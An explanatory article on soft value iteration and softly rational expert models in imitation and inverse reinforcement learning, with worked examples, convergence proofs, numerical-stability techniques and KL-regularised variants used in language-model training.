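# Soft value iteration and softly rational experts in imitation and reward learning

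## Background: learning from an expert's behaviour

Imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are branches of machine learning that use a record of what an expert, such as a driver, a physician or another program, did in each situation it met. Imitation learning aims to produce a system that behaves as the expert does. IRL infers the expert's goal from its behaviour and expresses that goal as a numerical reward. IRL requires an assumption about how goals lead to actions, and many imitation methods rely on the same assumption. The most widely used assumption is that the expert is noisily rational, meaning that it takes better actions more often than worse ones but does not always take the best. Soft value iteration is the standard way to compute what such an expert would do.

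Learning from an expert's behaviour is useful because people often find a task easier to perform than to specify. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the weights for these factors. When teaching a teenager to drive, it is also easier to demonstrate than to list the weights.

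### The Markov decision process

Researchers in imitation and reward learning usually describe the expert's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of someone making a sequence of choices in a partly random world. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a traveller who can take a direct train or a route with changes that is slightly faster unless a connection fails. We can turn this example into a full MDP by adding invented numbers. The direct train takes 50 minutes. The other route takes 20 minutes to an interchange and 20 more to the office, but one time in five the first train runs late and the second leg takes 50 minutes, including the wait.

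The *states* are the situations the commuter can be in: at the home station, at the interchange on time, at the interchange late, or at the office. The *actions* are the choices available in each state: "direct" or "connecting" at home, and "board the next train" at the interchange. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, so "connecting" leads to the interchange on time with probability 0.8 and late with probability 0.2. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history, which is what "Markov" means. The *reward function* $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to each step from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$. For a commuter who cares only about time, it is minus the minutes the step takes. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. The commuter's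 trip always ends, so we can use $\gamma = 1$, but a task with no end needs $\gamma < 1$ to keep the total reward finite. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ describes someone's behaviour completely by giving the probability of each action in each state.

The value function of a policy is the total discounted reward that the policy earns on average from a given starting state:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

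The optimal value function $V^*(s)$ is the highest value that any policy can reach from $s$. The optimal Q-function scores single actions. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving optimally ever after:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big], \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

These definitions are circular, since the value of a state depends on the values of its successors. Value iteration resolves the circle by starting from any guess $V_0$ and applying one update over and over:

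$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_k(s')\big].$$

With $\gamma < 1$, each sweep shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to $V^*$ from any starting values. The commuter's problem takes two sweeps. Starting from zero everywhere, the first sweep gives $-20$ at the interchange on time and $-50$ at the interchange late. It also gives $-20$ at home, which is too high because the update does not yet count the second leg. The second sweep includes that leg, so "connecting" is now worth $-20 + 0.8(-20) + 0.2(-50) = -46$, against $-50$ for "direct". A third sweep changes nothing, so the connecting route is optimal by four minutes. An optimal policy gives positive probability only to actions with the highest $Q^*$ in their state, and it may mix tied actions in any proportion.

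### Copying the behaviour or finding the reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning learns a policy from a known reward. A learner who watches the commuter has the policy, or a sample of it, but not the reward. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) describes the data as a fixed log of states, actions and next states.

The imitation learner treats the expert's actions in this log as correct answers. The simplest version fits a mapping from states to actions, as in training a classifier. Abbeel and Ng's experiments included an even cruder baseline, which repeats the expert's action in states where it has seen the expert act and acts at random everywhere else. Such imitation works poorly on a highway, because the traffic is different each time and a driver who replays a recorded trajectory will soon crash.

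A learned reward can remain useful after a change in the environment makes the old policy a poor choice. Suppose the railway becomes less punctual and the first train now runs late half the time. The connecting route is then worth $-55$, and the direct train becomes the better choice. A learner that copied the old policy would still take the connecting route, but one that had inferred that the commuter cares about journey time could run value iteration again and switch to the direct train. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a milder change, in which the environment gains some extra states and the learned reward is still a useful starting point. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) add that a reward may also be preferable when the system has to outperform the human or when people need to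 be able to interpret it.

The two aims overlap in practice, because inferring a reward is also one way to imitate. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, for example, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a car has just collided or is in the middle lane, and looks for a policy whose expected feature totals are close to the expert's. If the totals match, the expected reward matches too, whatever the true weights are. The algorithm can therefore perform about as well as the expert under the expert's true reward without identifying that reward. This is enough for teaching a car to drive, but not for a researcher who, in one of Kang's examples, wants to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit. Skalse and Abate likewise say that inferred preferences must be as faithful as possible if the purpose is to learn what someone wants, but need not be true if they are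 only used for imitation.

### Why actions alone do not reveal goals

Inferring an expert's reward from its behaviour requires a rule for how the expert would behave under a given reward, which the literature calls the behavioural model. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, without such a model, no amount of data can determine both the expert's goals and the way it pursues them.

They describe a person as a pair, a reward function and a "planner", where the planner is whatever turns a reward into a policy, including any biases and mistakes. They then assume that the observer knows the environment and the person's policy perfectly, so further observation would add nothing. Even so, for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces the policy from the reward, because a planner can simply output that policy whatever the reward is. Different pairs can therefore explain the same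 behaviour equally well. The commuter who changes trains every morning could dislike long journeys and plan competently, care about nothing and change trains out of habit, or love long journeys and plan so badly that they pick the worst option every time.

The same gap shows up in the probabilities. To score a reward $R$ by how well it explains a policy $\pi$, an observer needs

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

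and this expression has no value until someone supplies $P(p)$, a view about which planners are likely. So every IRL method brings in an assumption about the demonstrator from outside the data. A fully accurate one is out of reach, since, as Skalse and Abate remark, it would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Researchers have to make do with something simple.

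### Two problems with a perfect expert

The simplest assumption is that the expert behaves optimally. Ng and Russell (2000) made this assumption in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and found that the set is large.

In the commuter's case four numbers make up the reward, one each for the direct train, the first leg, the second leg when on time and the second leg when late. "Connecting" is optimal whenever

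$$r_{\text{first}} + 0.8\,r_{\text{on time}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{late}} \;\ge\; r_{\text{direct}}.$$

An optimal expert's behaviour reveals only that single inequality. If four numbers violate it, the same numbers with their signs flipped satisfy it, so about half of all possible rewards explain the behaviour perfectly. One of these rewards is minus the number of minutes taken, but another reflects a strong liking for the coffee at the interchange. Setting all four numbers to zero also works, because every policy is then optimal.

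Ng and Russell's general condition has the same form. Jordan Alexander (2018), in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, sets it out for rewards that depend only on the state. Write $a_1$ for the action the expert takes in each state, $P_a$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, $I$ for the identity matrix and $R$ for the list of state rewards. The expert is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

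$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\succeq\; 0,$$

where $\succeq$ means that the inequality holds in every state. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is just the expert's value function, so the condition amounts to this: on average, the expert's action must lead to states at least as valuable as those any alternative leads to. Putting $R = 0$ satisfies it in every MDP.

More data from the same expert does not settle which reward the expert is optimising. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell (1998) with observing that the problem remains ill-posed even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward never changes which policy is best. The ambiguity that matters, according to Gleave and Toyer (2022) in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is that two rewards can favour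 the same actions in the states the expert visited but different actions in states the demonstrations never reached. Ng and Russell chose among the remaining rewards with rules of thumb, preferring small rewards that separate the expert's actions from the next best ones by a wide margin. These rules select a reward, but nothing in the demonstrations supports it over the others.

Real demonstrators also make mistakes, which a model of perfect choice does not allow. Suppose the log shows the commuter taking the connecting route on 99 mornings and the direct train on one. Given a reward, the probability of a sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices, as *Showing versus Doing*, a paper on teaching by demonstration, states. If the reward makes the direct train even slightly worse, an optimal expert takes it with probability zero, so the whole product is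 zero. The hypothesis that the commuter prefers the direct train also gets zero, because of the other 99 mornings, so the observer cannot conclude that a preference for the connecting route fits the log better.

The only rewards that remain possible are those that give the two routes exactly the same total. Each mistake in a new state requires another exact tie, so in a task of any size the demonstrations may be optimal only for trivial rewards, which give every policy the same total. The two problems make each other worse here, since an observer who assumes the expert is perfect may have to conclude that it has no preferences.

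Data from experts is usually imperfect. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) call their driving and navigation records "inherently noisy and imperfect", and Ng and Russell had already listed suboptimal experts as an important open problem. One early fix kept the optimal expert as the ideal but allowed deviations from it. Armstrong and Mindermann trace this approach to Ratliff and colleagues, who added slack variables to the optimality constraints in 2006, and report that the field has since mostly moved to models that treat the expert's choices as random.

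### Softmax, entropy and the softly rational expert

The usual way to build such an expert is the softmax function, which turns a list of action values into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\alpha\big)}.$$

The exponential is positive and increasing, so every action has some probability, and actions with higher values have more. The temperature $\alpha > 0$ has the same units as the values and sets how large a difference between them must be to noticeably affect behaviour. Many papers write its inverse, $\beta = 1/\alpha$, and some swap the two symbols.

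Shannon entropy measures how random the resulting choice is. If the $n$ available actions have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, their entropy is

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log\frac{1}{p_i}.$$

Entropy is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. With two actions and natural logarithms, the maximum is $\log 2$, about 0.69. For the commuter, with values of $-46$ and $-50$, the figures are as follows.

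| Temperature (minutes) | Probability of connecting | Probability of direct | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.69 |

The table depends only on the four-minute gap between the values, so adding an hour to both routes would not change it. As the temperature falls towards zero, the commuter approaches the perfect optimiser of value iteration. As it rises without limit, the two routes become equally likely to be chosen.

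At a temperature of one minute, the log of 100 mornings now has a probability of about 0.003 if the connecting route is four minutes better, and about $e^{-398}$ if it is four minutes worse. The single direct trip is weak evidence against a strong preference, which is roughly how a sensible observer would judge it. Gleave and Toyer say a main attraction of stochastic expert models for human data is that they give any set of demonstrations positive probability and can treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes.

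A softly rational expert is a demonstrator that takes every available action with positive probability but favours those it values more. Versions differ mainly in whether the softmax over actions uses the ordinary $Q^*$ or "soft" Q-values, which come from a modified Bellman equation and include a bonus for the entropy of later choices.

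## How soft value iteration computes an expert

Soft value iteration computes the version of the softly rational expert whose softmax uses soft Q-values. This expert follows the soft-optimal policy, which maximises expected discounted reward plus a bonus for random choice:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha\,H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

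Here $H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))$ is the entropy of the expert's choice in state $s_t$, and the temperature $\alpha$ converts entropy into units of reward. If the commuter's temperature is four minutes, tossing a coin between the two routes gives an entropy bonus of $4\log 2$, or about 2.8 minutes.

The total bonus over a task is $\alpha$ times the policy's causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the expert's actions, given what it knows when it takes each one. Gleave and Toyer point out that the entropy of the whole sequence of states and actions would also include randomness in the environment, so maximising it would favour actions with uncertain outcomes. At the same temperature, the commuter would then get a bonus worth about two minutes for boarding a train that might run late.

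Ordinary value iteration assumes fixed rewards, but the entropy bonus depends on the policy. *Note on Maximum Entropy RL and Soft Value Iteration* (Sun, 2021) shows this dependence by adding the bonus to each action's reward. In terms of rewards, the sum is $R - \alpha\log\pi(a \mid s)$, so an action is worth less the more often the expert takes it. Dynamic programming still works because the choice in a single state can be solved exactly once the values of later states are known.

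### A single choice

Suppose the expert chooses once among $n$ actions with values $q_1,\dots,q_n$. It needs the probabilities that maximise

$$\sum_a p_a q_a + \alpha\sum_a p_a\log\frac{1}{p_a} \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_a p_a = 1.$$

A Lagrange multiplier $\eta$ brings the constraint into the objective as the term $-\eta\,(\sum_a p_a - 1)$. Setting the derivative with respect to each $p_a$ to zero gives

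$$q_a - \alpha\log p_a - \alpha - \eta = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_a = e^{-1-\eta/\alpha}\,e^{q_a/\alpha}.$$

The first factor is the same for every action, and the constraint fixes its value, which gives the softmax $p_a = e^{q_a/\alpha}/Z$ with $Z = \sum_b e^{q_b/\alpha}$. This maximum is unique because entropy is strictly concave.

To find the value of this choice, take the logarithm of the softmax and rearrange:

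$$q_a + \alpha\log\frac{1}{p_a} = \alpha\log Z \quad\text{for every action } a.$$

A less valuable action is rarer and so has a larger second term, and the two differences cancel exactly. The average over actions is therefore also $\alpha\log Z$, which makes the value of the choice

$$V = \alpha\log\sum_a e^{q_a/\alpha}.$$

The soft value is the scaled log-sum-exp of the action values. With values of $-46$ and $-50$ and a temperature of four minutes, it is $-44.7$. The commuter's average journey is 47.1 minutes, about a minute longer than the better route, but the entropy bonus is worth 2.3 minutes.

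### The soft Bellman equation

In a task with several steps, the value of an action includes everything that follows it. Whatever the expert does now, its best continuation is to act soft-optimally from the next state. The formula for a single choice therefore applies in every state, with soft Q-values in place of the fixed numbers $q_a$:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \alpha\log\sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big),$$

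$$\pi(a\mid s) = \exp\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\alpha\big).$$

The first line is the soft Bellman equation, which is the ordinary Bellman equation with the maximum replaced by a log-sum-exp. The soft Q-value includes the entropy bonus for all later choices but not for the current one, whose bonus enters through $V(s)$. In the commuter's problem, only one action is available at the interchange, so there is no later entropy. The soft Q-values at home therefore equal the ordinary ones, and the probabilities worked out earlier are already soft-optimal.

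Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2020), in *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the algorithm from Ziebart's doctoral thesis. For a task with a fixed number of steps $H$, it runs backwards from the end:

```
V[H](s) = 0 for every state s
for t = H-1 down to 0:
    for every state s:
        for every action a:
            Q[t](s,a) = sum over s' of P(s'|s,a) * (R(s,a,s') + gamma * V[t+1](s'))
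        V[t](s)    = alpha * log( sum over a of exp(Q[t](s,a) / alpha) )
        pi[t](a|s) = exp(Q[t](s,a) / alpha) / sum over b of exp(Q[t](s,b) / alpha)
```

One pass gives the exact answer. The policy depends on the time step because an action's value changes with the number of steps left. For instance, moving to a state with many possibilities has no value on the last step.

A discounted task with no end has no last step to start from. Every moment has the same future ahead of it, however, so a single value function and a single policy suffice, and the algorithm repeats the update until the values stop changing:

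```
V(s) = 0 for every state s
repeat:
    for every state s and action a:
        Q(s,a) = sum over s' of P(s'|s,a) * (R(s,a,s') + gamma * V(s'))
    for every state s:
        V_new(s) = alpha * log( sum over a of exp(Q(s,a) / alpha) )
    change = largest |V_new(s) - V(s)|
    V = V_new
until change < tolerance * (1 - gamma) / gamma
pi(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) / alpha) / sum over b of exp(Q(s,b) / alpha)
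```

### Why the updates converge

Ordinary value iteration converges because taking a maximum never magnifies a difference. If two lists of numbers differ by at most $\Delta$ in every entry, their maxima also differ by at most $\Delta$. Log-sum-exp has the same property, which mathematicians call being non-expansive. Let $x$ and $y$ be two such lists. Then $x_a \le y_a + \Delta$ for every action, and therefore

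$$\alpha\log\sum_a e^{x_a/\alpha} \;\le\; \alpha\log\Big(e^{\Delta/\alpha}\sum_a e^{y_a/\alpha}\Big) \;=\; \Delta + \alpha\log\sum_a e^{y_a/\alpha}.$$

Swapping $x$ and $y$ gives the opposite inequality, so the two results differ by at most $\Delta$.

Now apply one sweep of soft value iteration to two different guesses, $V$ and $W$, whose largest difference is $D$. The rewards are the same in both and cancel. Averaging over next states cannot increase the difference, and discounting multiplies it by $\gamma$. The Q-values therefore differ by at most $\gamma D$, and so do the new state values. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, an update that shrinks all differences in this way has exactly one fixed point. If $V_{\text{soft}}$ denotes that fixed point, the largest error after $k$ sweeps satisfies

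$$\max_s |V_k(s) - V_{\text{soft}}(s)| \;\le\; \gamma^k \max_s |V_0(s) - V_{\text{soft}}(s)|.$$

Kang gives this proof in full for a temperature of one, and Gleave and Toyer trace the result through Haarnoja and colleagues to Fox and colleagues. The same argument shows that the remaining error is at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the last change, which justifies the stopping rule in the pseudocode.

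A task with one state shows the convergence in numbers. Two actions pay 1 and 0, and both lead back to the same state. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 1$, each sweep computes

$$V_{k+1} = \log\big(e^{1+0.9V_k} + e^{0.9V_k}\big) = 0.9\,V_k + \log(e+1) \approx 0.9\,V_k + 1.313.$$

Starting from zero, the iteration produces values of 1.31, 2.50, 3.56 and so on, approaching 13.13. The ordinary optimal value is 10, which comes from always taking the better action. The soft-optimal expert takes that action 73% of the time, so its discounted reward is 7.31, and the entropy bonus adds the remaining 5.82.

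The error in this example shrinks by exactly a tenth per sweep and is below 0.01 after 69 sweeps. This computation adds up in IRL, where soft value iteration is often one step inside a longer loop. The learner that Troussard and colleagues study reruns soft value iteration each time it adjusts its reward estimate.

Without discounting, the bound no longer shrinks. Soft values remain finite in a task with a fixed number of steps, but they may not in one that the expert can prolong. Suppose that one action ends the task with reward 0, while two others each give reward −1 and lead back to the same state. Choosing uniformly at random between those two earns an entropy bonus of $\alpha\log 2$ per step. When the temperature $\alpha$ is above about 1.44, this bonus exceeds the lost reward, so an expert could accumulate unlimited soft value by never finishing. *Will it Blend?* (2018) sketches an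 argument that undiscounted soft value iteration converges to an optimal policy that is certain to finish, but this cannot hold for the example at high temperatures, where no such policy exists.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) finds a similar failure when the discount factor depends on the action and can exceed 1. In its one-state example, a safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.5, and a risky action has a reward of −25 and a discount factor of 2. A perfect optimiser always takes the safe action and obtains a value of 20. A soft-optimal expert sometimes takes the risky action, and above a temperature of about 2.6 the soft Bellman equation has no finite solution.

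### Two routes and the value of having options

In the commuter's problem, soft and ordinary Q-values are equal. They differ when some actions leave the expert with more options later than others do. Consider an undiscounted task that starts in state A. The action "direct" ends the task with a reward of 1. The action "detour" gives no reward and leads to state B, where four actions each end the task with a reward of 0.5. A perfect optimiser takes the direct route.

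Soft value iteration starts at B. At a temperature of 1, the soft value there is

$$V(B) = \log\big(4e^{0.5}\big) = 0.5 + \log 4 \approx 1.89.$$

The detour pays nothing on the way, so its soft Q-value at A is also 1.89, against 1 for the direct route. The softmax then gives the detour a probability of

$$\pi(\text{detour}\mid A) = \frac{e^{1.89}}{e^{1.89}+e^{1}} \approx 0.71.$$

At a temperature of 0.1, the four options add only $0.1\log 4$, or 0.14, to the value of B, and the expert takes the detour less than 3% of the time.

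| Temperature | Soft value of B | Probability of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 2.6% |
| 0.36 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.89 | 71% |
| 10 | 14.36 | 79% |

The expert goes through B more often because more paths lead through it, not because it has misjudged the rewards. Gleave and Toyer show that when transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, the soft-optimal policy gives each complete path a probability proportional to $\exp(\text{total reward}/\alpha)$. At a temperature of 1, the direct path has weight $e^1 = 2.72$, and each of the four paths through B has weight $e^{0.5} = 1.65$. The direct path is the most likely single path, at 29% against 18% for each of the others, but the four paths through B have a combined probability of 71%.

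Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the same rule from a problem in probability. Levine assumes that each step counts as "optimal" with probability $\exp(\text{reward})$, then computes how likely each action is given that every step was optimal. This computation passes probabilities backwards from the last step, and in a deterministic task it is soft value iteration in exponential form. With random transitions, the path formula no longer holds because the expert cannot choose which outcome occurs. The soft Bellman equation therefore averages over next states before taking the exponential.

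Pitis calls the entropy bonus an "option premium", the extra value of choosing an action over having someone else impose it. At B, with a temperature of 1, the premium is $\log 4$, or 1.39. Under the formulas, removing an action that the expert takes with probability $p$ lowers the soft value by $-\alpha\log(1-p)$. Closing one of the four routes out of B lowers it by $\log(4/3)$, about 0.29, while removing an action that the expert rarely takes hardly changes it.

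Whether this describes a real demonstrator depends on what the options are. Someone unsure what they will want later may well prefer to keep four possibilities open, but the bonus is just as large if all four actions lead to the same place. A Boltzmann-rational expert, whose softmax uses ordinary Q-values, is unaffected by the number of options at B and takes the detour 38% of the time at the same temperature.

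### Low and high temperatures

The size of the premium has a simple limit. For any list of $n$ action values,

$$\max_a Q(s,a) \;\le\; \alpha\log\sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big) \;\le\; \max_a Q(s,a) + \alpha\log n.$$

The lower bound holds because the sum includes the largest term, and the upper bound holds because the sum has $n$ terms, none larger than that one. State B reaches the upper bound, since its four actions are equally good.

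Over an endless discounted task with at most $n$ actions in each state, the excess can build up at every step, so

$$V^*(s) \;\le\; V_{\text{soft}}(s) \;\le\; V^*(s) + \frac{\alpha\log n}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the one-state task, this puts the soft value between 10 and 16.93, and the actual value is 13.13. *From Convex Optimization to MDPs* (2021), a review of solution methods, credits Kamanchi and colleagues with a version of the upper bound that is smaller by a factor of $\gamma$. The smaller bound is correct for Q-values, which leave out the entropy of the first choice, but it is too tight for state values. The one-state task with two equally good actions would be a counterexample.

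The bounds imply that the soft values approach the ordinary ones as the temperature falls to zero, but the entropy bonus can still make the expert favour one action over another with exactly the same ordinary value. For example, if the direct route also yielded 0.5, the expert would take the detour 80% of the time at every temperature.

As the temperature rises without limit, the expert maximises causal entropy alone. In an endless discounted task where every state has the same number of actions, it picks every action equally often, as the commuter does. In the two-route task, the probability of the detour instead approaches 80%, because the expert spreads its behaviour evenly over five complete paths, four of which take the detour.

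### Keeping the exponentials in range

Low temperatures can also cause numerical overflow, because dividing by a small $\alpha$ can make the exponential too large for a computer to store. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) gives the largest usable exponent as about 710 in double precision, 88.7 in single precision and 11 in half precision. In the one-state task at a temperature of 0.1, the better action has $Q/\alpha = 100$, which exceeds the single- and half-precision limits.

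Large negative exponents cause the opposite problem. If the commuter's temperature is 0.4 minutes, the exponents are $-115$ and $-125$. Single precision rounds both exponentials to zero, and the program then takes the logarithm of zero.

The standard remedy is to subtract the largest value, $m = \max_a Q(s,a)$, before exponentiating and to add it back afterwards:

$$\alpha\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha} = m + \alpha\log\sum_a e^{(Q(s,a)-m)/\alpha}.$$

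The two sides are mathematically equal, but the largest exponent on the right is zero, so the sum lies between 1 and $n$. Any term that still rounds to zero is too small to affect the result noticeably. For the commuter, the formula becomes $-46 + 0.4\log(1+e^{-10})$, which is just above $-46$.

Blanchard and colleagues analysed the rounding errors and found the shifted formulas about as accurate as the original ones. They also found that dividing each shifted exponential by the sum usually gives more accurate softmax probabilities than computing $\exp((Q-V)/\alpha)$, even though the two expressions are mathematically equal.

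### Starting from a reference policy

The entropy bonus treats all actions alike before it considers their values. A common variant starts from a reference policy $\pi_0$, which may already favour some actions, and penalises the expert for departing from it. The penalty is $\alpha$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)},$$

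which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. Expanding the logarithm shows that this is the original problem with $\alpha\log\pi_0(a\mid s)$ added to the reward. The same derivation then gives

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \pi_0(a\mid s)\exp\big(\beta Q(s,a)\big), \qquad V(s) = \alpha\log\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid s)\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big),$$

with $\beta = 1/\alpha$. The convergence proof needs no new idea, because the weights $\pi_0$ appear on both sides of the inequality. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) proves the non-expansion property in this form. At high temperatures the policy returns to $\pi_0$, and at low ones it concentrates on the best actions that $\pi_0$ allows. An action with zero probability under $\pi_0$ keeps zero probability at every temperature.

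*Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2026) describes the entropy bonus as the special case of the penalty in which the reference policy is uniform. In an endless task where every state has the same number of actions, the two objectives differ only by a constant, so they give the same policy. In the two-route task they give different policies. A uniform reference at B gives each action a weight of one quarter, which cancels the $\log 4$ and leaves $V(B) = 0.5$. The penalty therefore removes the reward for reaching a state with more options, and the expert takes the detour 38% of the time at a temperature of 1.

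Developers use the reference-policy variant to train language models from human feedback. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and an action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A reward model trained on human judgements scores the finished response. The reference is usually the model as it was before this stage of training, and the penalty discourages the new model from moving far from it in ways that exploit errors in the reward model. The weight on the penalty is $\alpha$ here and $\beta$ in Do and colleagues' notation.

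For a prompt $x$ and a complete response $y$ with reward $R(x,y)$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\exp\big(R(x,y)/\alpha\big).$$

A model that writes one token at a time can produce exactly this distribution, but only if it weighs each token by its soft Q-value. Suppose the reference model starts its response with token A or token B, with equal probability. Every response that starts with A earns 0.5. Of the responses that start with B, half earn 1 and half earn 0. The average reward under the reference model is 0.5 for both tokens, so a softmax over these averages gives A and B equal probability.

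At a temperature of 0.1, however, the soft value after the second token is

$$0.1\log\big(\tfrac12 e^{10} + \tfrac12\big) \approx 0.93,$$

and the optimal policy chooses that token about 99% of the time, because it can then steer towards the responses that earn 1. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, draws the same distinction for the case where the reference is the model that generated the training data. Updating each token by that model's ordinary advantage, meaning how far the token beats the model's average, generally leads to a different distribution over responses. Using optimal soft values leads to the one above.

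### When the table is too large

The algorithms above store a number for every state and action and visit all of them in each sweep. That is impossible for a language model, whose states are all the texts it might have written so far, or for a robot with continuous positions and movements. Larger systems replace the table with a neural network $Q_\theta(s,a)$ and train it on sampled transitions. For each transition from $s$ to $s'$, training moves $Q_\theta(s,a)$ towards the target

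$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha\log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q_\theta(s',a')/\alpha\big).$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) developed this idea into an algorithm called soft Q-learning. The algorithm stores past transitions and updates the network on random batches of them. With continuous actions, the sum in the target becomes an integral, which the algorithm estimates from samples.

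Kang points out that a single sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of the soft Bellman update, but the squared error overestimates on average how badly $Q_\theta$ violates the soft Bellman equation, because it also includes the variance of the target. If training adjusts both the prediction and the target, the network may reduce the loss by giving the possible next states similar values, even when their true values differ. Holding the target fixed while fitting the prediction avoids this problem, since each round is then an ordinary regression towards one sweep of soft value iteration. However, the convergence proof covers only exact sweeps, and a network's approximation errors can accumulate across rounds.

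The sum over actions is easy to compute for a language model because the vocabulary is finite. The model already outputs one number per token, called a logit, and applies a softmax to these logits. Do and colleagues describe an earlier method, TBRM, that treats the logits as soft Q-values and trains the model to satisfy the soft Bellman equation.

Their own method does without a separate value network. It uses the soft advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, computed for the policy that the model currently follows. They prove that

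$$\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)} = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

holds for every state and action only if that policy is optimal, and they train the model to reduce the squared gap between the two sides. For reasoning tasks they treat a whole response as a single action and estimate its advantage by comparing its reward with the penalised rewards of other sampled responses to the same prompt. On mathematics and programming benchmarks, this improved on the existing methods they compared it with.

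## Three expert models that share a name

The soft-optimal expert is one of three models that researchers call "Boltzmann". The name comes from statistical physics, where the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. All three models use an exponential to set probabilities, but they apply it to different quantities. The Boltzmann-rational expert uses ordinary Q-values, and the soft-optimal expert uses soft Q-values. The trajectory-level expert gives each whole path a probability that rises exponentially with the path's total reward.

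A paper's wording often does not show which model it uses. The "Boltzmann policy" in *Showing versus Doing* is Boltzmann-rational, but Pitis uses the same phrase for the soft-optimal policy, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) calls soft-optimal action probabilities a "Boltzmann distribution". The safest check is the equation that defines Q. A maximum over next actions means the expert is Boltzmann-rational, and a log-sum-exp means it is soft-optimal.

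### What the expert expects of its later choices

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert tries to maximise its total reward and so is more likely to choose actions with larger $Q^*(s,a)$. This gives the Boltzmann-rational policy. They interpret the inverse temperature as the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to pick good actions. In this model the expert plans perfectly, and noise affects only its choice of action.

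However, $Q^*$ is the value of an action if every later choice is optimal, and this expert will be just as noisy at the next step as it is now. It therefore plans without accounting for its own future mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls these values "hard Q" and contrasts them with the "internally consistent" soft Q.

The soft-optimal model comes from *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010). This expert knows its own future policy exactly. Its soft Q-values are the reward it will earn under that policy, including the reward lost through its worse choices, plus the entropy bonus.

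Skalse and Abate suggest this may be a plausible model of bounded rationality, because someone who sometimes makes mistakes will avoid plans that are sensitive to them. The model captures some of this caution. Suppose that state X offers two actions worth 0 each, and state Y offers one worth 0 and one worth −2. A Boltzmann-rational expert is indifferent between X and Y, since the best action in both is worth 0. At a temperature of 1, the soft values of X and Y are 0.69 and 0.13, so a soft-optimal expert choosing between them picks X, where no mistake can do harm, 64% of the time.

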